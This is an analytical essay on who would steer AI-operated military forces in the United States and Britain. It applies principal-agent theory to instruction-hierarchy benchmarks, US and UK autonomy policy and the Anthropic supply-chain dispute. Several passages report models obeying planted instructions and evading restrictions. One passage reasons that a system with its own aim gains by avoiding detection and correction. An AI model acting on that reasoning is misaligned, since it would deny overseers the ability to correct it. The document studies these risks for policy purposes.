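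Models follow such rankings unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) gave 32 model configurations more than 2,300 tests in which a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one. The worst configuration followed the higher-ranked instruction 32.9 percent of the time and the best 97.8 percent. The average was 84.6 percent when a user contradicted the instructions of whoever had set up the system, and 69.6 percent when the conflicting instruction was hidden in material the model had retrieved with a tool, such as a batch of emails.

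McCauley and colleagues also found that several models were better at refusing unauthorised actions than at ignoring planted instructions to change the facts in their answers. In an army, such a system might reject a forged order to fire but pass a false report up to its commanders.

Real chains of command have more levels than these tests. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test with many ranked sources. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this test used up to 12 levels and that the best of ten leading models got 42.7 percent of the tasks right. GPT-5.4 got 39.5 percent, though it had scored above 99 percent on tests with two levels. Accuracy also dropped about eight points when the same ranking appeared as scores instead of positions. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

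*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models and found that some followed the ranking, some reversed it and some ignored it. In one small model, the researchers could also tell from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. A similar method might one day let an overseer tell whom a system will obey, which a minister cannot do by examining a general's brain. The method is a long way from military use, since the conflicts in the study were about things like formatting and wording.

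Such failures also happen outside tests. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which a model had instructions to post its results only to a messaging service. The model instead followed instructions in a public code repository, which had no authority over it, and got around its restrictions to do so.

Better training may reduce these errors, but somebody still has to decide the ranking. Neither the president nor Congress ranks above the other, because each has authority over different matters. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* makes a related point about AI in general, that a source with permission to direct a task may not have permission to change or cancel it. An engineer who ranked either one's instructions above the other's would be settling a dispute that the Constitution leaves to politicians.

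A system that follows its ranking also won't take complaints to Congress the way the Joint Chiefs did over the bombing of North Vietnam. This removes a way of evading civilian orders, but also a protection. Forethought points to South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, when several commanders refused orders and probably prevented something worse. In Avant's theory, foot-dragging is slack whether the order was wise, foolish or illegal.

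### Defaults in place of habits

An army's habits can outlast the war that formed them by decades. The closest equivalent in an AI system is its defaults, or what it does when no instruction covers the case. Defaults matter because orders are always incomplete. A commander who tells a system to secure a district leaves it to decide how much force to use. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that some of the features that attract armed forces to language-model agents, such as taking initiative and interpreting instructions, also displace human judgement.

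A model's defaults should be much easier to change than an army's culture, since a developer can alter every copy at once. But this uniformity could make reform harder for civilians. If copies of a single model ran every headquarters, civilians would have no dissenter like Petraeus to promote. If that model had been trained mostly on records of conventional battles and treated a guerrilla war as a conventional one, every headquarters would make the same mistake, and none would produce a study like PROVN. A government could guard against this by using several different models, but it would then have more of them to supervise.

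### Three systems on one scale

A line like the one in the earlier example can show how freely a force may attack without human approval. At 0 a person must approve every attack, and at 100 none needs approval. Suppose the executive wants 70 and the legislature wants 20. As before, any correction that requires a new law needs both to agree.

Suppose the force runs on an AI system that obeys whoever configures it. The executive commands the force, so its staff choose the settings, and the system delivers 70. The legislature can lower that number only by passing a law, which the executive blocks. The deadlock that protected the army in the earlier example now protects whoever controls the settings.

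If the system has an aim of its own at 40, and changing the system takes the agreement of both branches, it can stay at 40, just as an army with that preference could. This is Avant's original prediction applied to a machine, and it has the same weak point. An executive that can see what the system is doing, and can retrain it without asking the legislature, will get 70. The system stays at 40 only if the executive can't see the problem or needs something from the legislature to fix it, such as money for a replacement.

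A system could also obey the executive only up to a legal limit. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* describes agents that refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. If the law sets the limit at 30, the system delivers 30. The executive would like to raise the limit and the legislature would like to lower it, so neither can get a new law past the other. If the limit were 10, both would prefer a higher one and would settle on one between 20 and 30.

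| System | Executive at 70, legislature at 20 | One cabinet at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys whoever configures it | 70 | 70 |
| Has an aim of its own at 40 | 40, if correcting it takes both branches | 70 if the cabinet can see and correct it, otherwise 40 |
| Obeys within a legal limit of 30 | 30 | 30 until the cabinet's majority changes the law |

The legal limit is much weaker under cabinet government, for the reason Moe and Caldwell gave about bureaucracies, but the majority still has to vote publicly to change it.

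The system with an aim of its own is the hard case for a cabinet. Suppose the system is at 40, and the cabinet's monitors have an even chance of noticing and correcting it to 70. The cabinet then gets 55 on average, whereas an officer who feared dismissal might have delivered 70 from the start. The system loses nothing by staying at 40 until someone notices, because the correction only moves it to where it would have been if it had obeyed. If retraining would also remove its aim for good, a system that could foresee this would have a reason to comply, but an equally good reason to avoid detection.

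The outcome is worse if the system itself aims for 90. If overseers can see this, they will bring it down to 70 under either constitution, since even the executive doesn't want more than that. Otherwise they get 90, even with a single cabinet.

A legal limit also depends on who interprets the law. If the executive's lawyers decide that a limit of 30 allows 45, and the system accepts their reading, it delivers 45. But if the system relies on its own reading, its designers have given it some of the independence they wanted to avoid. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* considers whether a robot should refuse orders that are manifestly unlawful, break the rules of engagement or even appear immoral. For Avant's purposes, a robot that refuses lawful orders on moral grounds has an aim of its own, even if that aim is good.

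This doesn't make plain obedience the safer choice. *Law-Following AI* warns that government AI agents may follow unlawful orders much more readily unless someone designs them to follow the law.

### Who gets the slack?

If an AI system is obedient, the discretion that officers used to have passes to the people who configure and command it. A president who wants 70 can't simply enter that number. Staff have to decide which targets need approval, how certain the system must be before it fires, and what it does when it loses contact with headquarters. If those staff privately prefer 40 and the president's aides can't follow the technical details, the staff can choose settings that amount to 40, and the machine will carry them out exactly.

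Officers, officials or a supplier's engineers may choose these settings. The officers have careers and budgets to protect, know more about the work than their superiors, and can call a congressional committee, so Avant's theory applies to them much as it did to the generals of 1962.

Changing how the US Army fought in Vietnam meant changing what thousands of officers expected from their careers. A president who wanted an AI-operated force to fight differently might have to persuade or replace only a few dozen people. This would make the force much more responsive, including to a president who wanted something terrible. Forethought makes this argument about coups, pointing out that a perfectly aligned AI is no protection if the leader it serves is staging the coup.

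Many forces will probably combine officers and AI systems for some time. An officer who has to approve every attack a system proposes can still refuse or delay, so he keeps some of the slack that Avant described. But if he receives two hundred proposals a day and has no staff to check them, he will probably approve nearly all. The person who set the system's defaults will then have more influence over the fighting than the officer does.

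## Who would steer AI-operated forces in the United States?

Authority over American forces is still divided as Avant described, with the president commanding them and Congress paying for them. AI gives a third party influence, because the armed forces get many of their most capable models from companies that keep retraining and updating those models. The companies that made the Army's rifles in 1962 had no comparable influence over how infantrymen used the rifles.

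| Who | What they can do alone | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| President and Defense Department | Command the forces, configure and deploy systems, write policy, set contract terms | They need money from Congress, and some changes need a statute |
| Congress | Withhold money, hold hearings, reject nominees (the Senate) | A new law needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses |
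| Suppliers | Train models, set terms of use, issue updates, decline to sell | The government can buy from someone else |

The president can exert control fastest. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already do more on their own than their operators allow. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Removing that step would require changing procedures and perhaps some software, but the Pentagon might not have to buy anything, so Congress might have nothing to vote on.

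Congress can investigate without the president's consent, but finding a problem doesn't give it the power to fix it. In October 2026 its watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published a report on the Pentagon's AI weapons and other AI projects. Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials had told the GAO these projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

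Suppliers train a model before any official instructs it, so they shape what it does in situations its instructions don't cover. They can also forbid some uses by contract.

### The rules in December 2026

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

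The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to cyber tools or to systems that aren't weapons, so software that plans a campaign or recommends targets may fall largely outside it.

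Nobody has settled what "appropriate" means. American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It isn't clear whether the commander's original decision still allows the drones to hunt the tanks one by one. Whoever answers that question for the department has a good deal of control over how the drones fight.

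In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. No revised text appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the department missed the deadline or updated the directive without publishing it.

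The department's January 2026 AI strategy aims to give troops the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That month the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, also ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, so that a supplier could not forbid any use the law allows.

Congress has mostly asked for information about military AI. It does so in its annual defence authorisation acts, which set policy for the armed forces. The 2024 act requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act requires regular reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also states that AI should not compromise the principle that people carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 act requires the department to notify Congress when it waives the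 directive's reviews. It also sets up a team to develop standards for assessing AI models and a committee to prepare for more advanced ones.

Moe and Caldwell's argument suggests that a divided government will produce detailed rules, and detailed rules on autonomous weapons do exist. But the executive wrote them for itself and can easily rewrite them. For example, one sentence in Trump's June order cancelled the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security.

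The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the central rule into law. Its draft of the 2027 act, finished on 10 June, would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong limits in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

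Such a law would stop a secretary of defense from deleting the requirement, which a later Congress would struggle to restore over a veto. But the executive's lawyers would still decide how much judgment is appropriate.

### The advantage of moving first

The executive can field a system under its own policy. If Congress objects, it has to pass a bill, which the president can veto.

The earlier scale helps show how much this matters. At 0 a person must approve every attack, and at 100 no attack needs a person's approval. Suppose the president wants 70 and Congress is a single chamber of 100 members, whose middle members want 20. A bill passes with 51 votes, but overriding a veto takes 67. Suppose also that the 67th member, counting from the strictest to the most permissive, wants 55.

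The president can safely field a system at 55 because lowering the number would take 67 votes, and the 67th member already has what he wants. Most of Congress would prefer a far lower number but can't get it. If the president had needed a new law before fielding anything, Congress could have offered him 20, and he would have signed because he preferred 20 to 0. In this example, moving first gains him 35 points.

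It also tempts him to go too far. If he fields the system at 70, the 67th member would prefer a bill that sets the number at 41, because 41 is slightly closer to 55 than 70 is. The 66 stricter members would also prefer that bill, so Congress could override his veto and leave him worse off than if he had stopped at 55.

The advantage shifts to Congress when doing nothing ends the programme. Suppose the system needs new money every October, and without it the force goes back to human approval of every attack. Congress can offer the money on condition that the number is 20. The president will accept, because his alternative is 0. Congress can credibly threaten to withhold the money, because its middle members would rather have 0 than 55.

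In practice, continuing resolutions weaken this threat. When Congress can't agree on a budget in time, it usually passes one, which keeps existing programmes running at roughly the old level and normally forbids new ones. The armed forces spent the whole of fiscal year 2025 under a continuing resolution for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and in mid-November the Senate's defence spending bill was still a committee draft. Because a system already in service can continue at 55 under a continuing resolution, while one that hasn't started must wait, the department has a reason to get a system running before the money for new ones stops.

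A president can also dare Congress to withhold money from a whole department over one condition, and the bill the Senate committee drafted comes to about $1.07 trillion. Changing settings costs very little, so Congress may find no separate expense to cut. Its power over money is much more effective against a new fleet of drones than against a new instruction to drones the forces already own.

### A new command for autonomous weapons

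The department is now creating a headquarters that could test some of this. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. A memo of 30 November set October 2027 as the target for it to begin operating. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that such a command needs statutory authorisation. The officials in charge planned to consult Congress by the end of December, but said that without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

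This is a limited attempt to move first. Hegseth can delegate to the command only powers he already has, and he wants it to have some of the powers of a separate service, such as authority over buying equipment. The Senate must also confirm its commander. Senators can ask at the hearing how much human approval the nominee thinks an attack needs, and they can delay the appointment until they are satisfied with the answer.

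The memo also required the department to direct the services on careers in robotics by 4 December. Kennedy asked for counterinsurgency but never built a career path for it. Avant would expect officers to take autonomous warfare more seriously if they could see how it leads to promotion, although it will take several promotion lists to convince them.

Congress doesn't seem to object to more drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended nearly $92 billion above the president's discretionary request for areas it considered critical, including drones. It also complained that the armed forces were slow to incorporate lessons from recent battlefields into their training and doctrine. But *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. This resembles Avant's account of McNamara, in which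 Congress broadly shared the administration's aims but distrusted how it pursued them.

### Anthropic refuses the new terms

The best evidence about suppliers comes from a dispute over Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic. The Defense Department began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department.

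Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the government from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". These limits conflicted with Hegseth's January 2026 order on "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

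On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain and that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that he also said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months while it changed suppliers. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

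The department's case rests on reliability as well as authority. A commander who builds a plan around an AI model needs to know that its maker won't object halfway through. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the department has to worry when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president who uses autonomous weapons badly but can't remove the head of a software company. This should persuade those who think civilians have a right to be wrong.

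Anthropic objected to the penalty as well as the demand, arguing in court that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the department's legal authority and violated the Constitution. As the law blog Notice & Comment points out, the department could have used ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude, but it instead used a rarely invoked security statute. If officials can do that whenever a supplier rejects their terms, other companies will be more reluctant to refuse.

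### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It challenged his use of one, a defence procurement statute, in a federal trial court in San Francisco. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
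|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 act |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Strikes down the designation under the procurement statute |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 act, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, found in March that Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond, which probably violated its right to due process (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). DoW is the Department of War, a second name that the Defense Department has used since September 2025. Lin also found that the department had ignored safeguards Congress had written into the law, including a duty to consider less intrusive measures first. In August the government produced its internal record of the decision,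 which Lin described as "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

The D.C. Circuit judges were more willing to defer to Hegseth. When they heard the case in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the government could reasonably worry that the model was still unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September, Katsas wrote for himself and Rao that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

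Katsas and Rao's worry about unpredictability applies to every advanced language model, including those of suppliers who accept the department's terms. It supports excluding Claude in particular only when combined with distrust of Anthropic, and the department distrusted Anthropic largely because the company had insisted on its limits.

The September appeals ruling didn't cancel the August ruling, because they concern different statutes. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the September ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. The ruling doesn't revive Hegseth's much wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

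On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

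Congress has not settled the matter. The Senate committee's language on human judgment is the closest it has come to a legislative response, and it would bind the department whichever company supplied the software. But older acts of Congress largely decided the two cases. The 2018 act gave Hegseth the power that the D.C. Circuit upheld, and another statute contained the safeguards that Lin enforced against him. Congress had limited the executive in advance, probably without Claude in mind, but Lin could enforce those safeguards only because a private company sued.

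### How much of a say did the supplier have?

Anthropic is not a principal in Avant's sense, because nobody elected it and it did not give the armed forces a task. It could refuse to supply Claude for two purposes, but it could not stop the department from pursuing them with another model. By refusing, it kept the limits on Claude but lost the department's business.

Still, the company had some influence while the department depended on it. The government gave itself about six months to remove a product it had just called a security risk, whereas Truman replaced MacArthur in a day. An official who knows changing suppliers will take half a year has a reason to compromise, and would have a stronger one in the middle of a war. If only one company could supply an adequate model, its terms of use might constrain a president more than most acts of Congress do.

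Suppliers also differ from generals in that they can turn down the government's business and sue if it punishes them for doing so. An officer who refuses a lawful order risks a court martial. Generals have taken their complaints to Congress instead, as the Joint Chiefs did when they went to a Senate committee with theirs about the bombing of North Vietnam. Judges may therefore give suppliers some of the support that congressional committees have given generals. A judge can protect a company from punishment but can't make the department buy from it.

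The White House has since tried to remove this leverage. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to buy from several suppliers and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress.

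Contract clauses can stop a supplier from switching a system off, but they do much less to limit its influence through training. NSPM-11 calls for "steerability", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and it lets agencies customise commercial models or build their own. A department with enough skilled staff could use those powers to change a model's defaults, but a department without them would have to ask the supplier to make the change and trust that it had. Contracts also can't remove an aim that the supplier doesn't know its model has.

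### What the theory predicts

If the systems obey whoever configures them, Avant's reasoning implies that they will follow the president more closely than the Army followed Kennedy. When the president and Congress disagree about how freely AI systems may attack, the settings would probably move towards the president's position within months. Congress is likely to have more influence over things that need its money or votes, such as new fleets, new commands and senior appointments. Suppliers would probably matter most when the department can't easily replace them.

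The people around the systems should still behave much as Avant's generals did. The Autonomous Warfare Command threatens to take programmes and money away from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines, but it needs legislation from the committees that oversee those services. Avant's theory predicts that officers who dislike the command will ask those committees for help, and that it will start late or with fewer powers than Hegseth wants.

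The case would be evidence against her theory if the command opened on time in October 2027 with real control over the services' drones, even though Congress had refused the legislation and some of the services had asked Congress to intervene. If Congress passes the law willingly, the case won't test the theory, because the two principals will have agreed.

The prediction about settings would also fail if a president ordered less human approval for attacks, a majority in Congress objected but couldn't pass a law, funding continued, and attacks in the field still needed as much human approval a year later. Moving first would then have gained the president very little. Investigators could then check the settings. If nobody had changed them, officers or officials would have used the same kind of slack that the Army used in the 1960s. If someone had changed them and the systems still behaved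 as before, the systems would have either an aim of their own or a fault that looks like one.

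## Who would steer AI-operated forces in Britain?

A British prime minister can send the armed forces to war without asking Parliament. The power comes from the royal prerogative, a set of powers which legally belong to the Crown and ministers now use in its name. Fikfak and Hooper, in *Parliament's Secret War*, explain that entering an armed conflict is still legally the prime minister's decision. Full Fact's *Does parliament get a vote on military intervention?* quotes a House of Lords committee's view that Parliament has "no legal role" in authorising the use of force overseas.

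Ministers also approve the rules on when British forces may open fire. A cabinet that wanted AI systems to attack with less human approval could therefore change those rules without a new law or a vote.

### Money and the Armed Forces Act

The first of Parliament's two regular controls over the forces is the yearly vote of money, which for 2026 became law in July, according to Westminster Brief's *Royal Assent* (2026). The Commons can cut a department's request but can't add to it, and a government with a majority almost never loses such a vote. As in the United States, voting on money is a poor way to control the AI's settings.

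The second is the Armed Forces Act, through which Parliament now gives the consent the Crown has needed since 1689 to keep a standing army. Parliament renews the Act every five years. In the years between, ministers ask for an order that keeps it in force for one more year, as the defence minister Lord Coaker told peers in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025 Debate* (2025). The current renewal, UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026), would allow such orders until the end of 2031 if both Houses approve each one.

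The renewal bill had not received royal assent by 5 December 2026, according to UK Parliament's record of its progress. The Commons passed it in June. In October the House of Lords defeated the government by 259 votes to 173 over housing for single soldiers, as Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill* reports. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords took up the Commons' reply on 1 December. The old authority can't run beyond the end of the year, but the two Houses are unlikely to let it lapse over housing.

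AI could weaken this second lever. The Act contains military law, including the duty to obey lawful orders and the courts-martial that enforce it. If it lapsed, commanders could no longer punish a soldier who refused an order, and no cabinet could fight a war for long without that power. But AI systems don't need the threat of a court martial to obey, so a largely automated force could keep operating without the Act as long as its technicians kept working. To keep its control, Parliament would then need some other form of consent that it could renew or withhold, perhaps a licence for the systems themselves.

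### What one cabinet could order

Avant's theory predicts that an AI-operated force in Britain would follow the cabinet closely. If the cabinet wants a setting of 70 on the earlier scale of how freely a force may attack without human approval, an obedient system will operate at 70. The cabinet also leads the Commons majority that would have to object.

An obedient AI system would follow an American president almost as closely as a British government, so AI might narrow the gap in military responsiveness that Avant found between the two countries. The remaining gap would come from Congress's powers to investigate, withhold money and reject a commander, which a British opposition lacks.

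Avant counted quick obedience as adaptability, and it helped in Malaya. But quick obedience also removes a safeguard when the cabinet is wrong. In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, the head of the British armed forces, Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, asked for an unambiguous statement that the war would be lawful. The attorney general had already given the prime minister a long, hedged opinion. Boyce's request required a definite answer, and the attorney general said the war would be lawful.

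Boyce's request was a weak check, since it didn't stop the war, but it made a member of the government commit himself on a question that ministers had left vague. Boyce asked partly because he and the people he commanded might one day face prosecution. Lower down, a pilot can bring his bombs home because he isn't sure of the target, and a colonel can ask for an order in writing. These delays give ministers time to notice a mistake and other people time to hear about an abuse. If AI systems did most of the work, an admiral might still be there to ask such a question, but far fewer people below him could do so.

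Losing this friction would harm Britain more than the United States, because Britain has no separately elected authority to catch the cabinet's errors. The Commons can bring down a government, and a governing party can replace its leader, but both take longer than changing an AI system's settings, and MPs have to know that something has gone wrong. A legal limit built into the systems would block a minister's unlawful order, but it wouldn't stop a parliamentary majority willing to change the law, since British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament.

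Friction can also do harm, because officers who can delay a bad order can delay a good one, such as an order to stop shelling a town. Whether Britain should want obedient systems depends on whether it expects good or bad orders more often, and on how bad the worst order could be.

### The Syria vote

The best evidence that the cabinet is less unified than Avant supposed is a Commons vote in August 2013. David Cameron, who led a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, wanted to be able to join American air strikes on the Syrian government after a chemical attack near Damascus. He asked the Commons first and lost by 285 votes to 272. Seven MPs changing sides would have reversed the result, and 39 MPs from the coalition parties had voted against him. The law still allowed him to go ahead, but he promised not to. Two days later President Obama said he would also seek approval from Congress,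 and the strikes never took place.

The Commons resembled a second principal in that it stopped a prime minister from using force. But it could only refuse, not give the forces different orders, so no general could choose between its instructions and Cameron's. The vote was also about whether to fight, while Avant's theory applies to how an army fights once it has been sent. MPs have never had a comparable vote on that.

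The expectation of a vote has been uneven in practice:

| Year | Military action | Did the Commons vote first? |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Invasion of Iraq | Yes, and approved it |
| 2011 | Air strikes in Libya | No, it approved them two days after they began |
| 2013 | Support for French forces in Mali | No |
| 2013 | Strikes on the Syrian government | Yes, and refused |
| 2014 | Air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq | Yes, and approved them |
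| 2015 | Extension of those strikes to Syria | Yes, and approved it |
| 2018 | Strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites | No |
| 2024 | Strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen | No |

Ministers gave a reason each time they skipped the vote. Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action* records that they said the Mali deployment answered an emergency request and involved no combat role, and that they justified the 2018 strikes on humanitarian grounds. In 2019 a Commons committee proposed a resolution setting out when MPs expect to be consulted. According to Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war*, nothing came of it, partly because a non-binding resolution would have changed little. UK Parliament's summary of the committee's report explains that the committee wanted the government to keep the power to take military action, since a government can use it only while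 it has the confidence of the Commons. Backbenchers have since proposed laws requiring a vote, including the *Armed Conflict (Requirements) Bill* (Westminster Brief, 2026), but none has passed.

This convention is hard to apply to forces without soldiers. In August 2015, when the Commons had approved air strikes only in Iraq, an RAF drone strike in Syria killed two British members of Islamic State. Cameron told MPs more than two weeks later and called the strike self-defence. MPs press hardest for a vote when British troops may die. A cabinet sending only machines could argue, as ministers did over Mali, that the convention wasn't meant for that kind of deployment.

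### Coalition partners, the Treasury and the ministry

In a coalition government, some of the argument happens inside the cabinet. If the larger party wants 70 on the scale and its partner wants 40, the partner can make a limit of 55 a condition of joining the government. This is how coalition governments came to restrict their troops in Afghanistan. Officers can sometimes exploit the vague wording of such a deal, but an obedient AI system would run at 55. The partner would have difficulty checking the setting, especially if the defence secretary came from the other party.

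The Treasury has more day-to-day influence than any coalition partner. The government's ten-year plan for military equipment was due in the autumn of 2025 but appeared on 30 June 2026, according to the trade body techUK (2026). Defence officials had reportedly asked for an extra £28 billion and got £15 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Drones, fighters, armored vehicles* (2026). An army chief who wants more drones therefore has to satisfy both the Ministry of Defence and the Treasury. But a prime minister can overrule the Treasury, and the Treasury doesn't tell anyone how to fight. Its power resembles Congress's power over new fleets, except that the Treasury has no election separate from the prime minister's.

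Recent changes have shortened the chain of command inside the Ministry of Defence. Since 2025 the chief of the defence staff has commanded the heads of the navy, army and air force, who used to have more independence. In June 2026 ministers announced Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery), which reports directly to him. The UK government's *Defence Investment Plan* gives it £100 million over four years to work on automated planning, drone swarms, intelligence analysis and operations where the enemy is jamming signals. It works in sprints of six to nine months. The taskforce is tiny compared with the Autonomous Warfare Command planned in Washington, but ministers didn't need legislation to create it, and Parliament didn't have to confirm its head.

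The people at the top of this chain keep changing. Britain had two prime ministers and at least three defence secretaries in 2026. In July, *UK Government makes history with new Defence Secretary* (Thomas, 2026) described "governmental chaos" with no end in sight. Dan Jarvis presented the investment plan to the Commons just after he was appointed, and Wes Streeting had the job by October. A force that adapts in days would adapt to each of them in turn, whereas an army's habits would have reduced the effect of some of the changes.

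A minister who lasts a few months will also struggle to learn what the settings do. The officers and officials who configure the systems would then have more discretion, as British generals did in Helmand when ministers weren't watching closely. If a defence secretary ordered more human approval for attacks and the systems were still attacking under the old rule a year later, that would count against the prediction, because Britain has no counterpart to the US Congress that could have caused the delay.

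### Plans and rules

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 made the shift to AI and autonomy an immediate priority. According to the House of Lords Library, it calls for all three services to use a mix of crewed and uncrewed equipment. Its most ambitious idea is a network called the Digital Targeting Web. In the example given in UKPOL's *UK to Deploy ‘Digital Targeting Web’ and Launch New Cyber Command*, the network would let a ship's radar find a target and an F-35 or a drone attack it.

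The investment plan sets aside £1.8 billion for the web over four years and £5.5 billion for the digital network beneath it. *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that hundreds of soldiers had already used the web in an exercise in May 2026. Jarvis told the Commons that one purpose of the web is to cut the time between a decision and a strike (UK government, *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*). The plan describes the web as connecting "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors". A person may remain the decider, but whoever designs the software will choose which targets that person sees and in what order.

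The ministry's main rules for such systems are in JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI published in November 2024. Each part of the ministry has to name a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams have to assess a system's risks throughout its life. These are internal rules, like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and ministers can rewrite them without asking Parliament. The investment plan promises further policy frameworks on dependable and responsible AI. It also makes a new Uncrewed Systems Centre responsible for both promoting uncrewed systems and managing the standards for checking them, and those two roles may conflict.

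In its December 2023 report *Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems asked the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, keep AI out of nuclear command and put Parliament at the centre of decisions. The government replied in February 2024 that it didn't intend to adopt a definition. It also repeated that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. Without a definition, MPs would find it hard to show that a minister had broken this promise.

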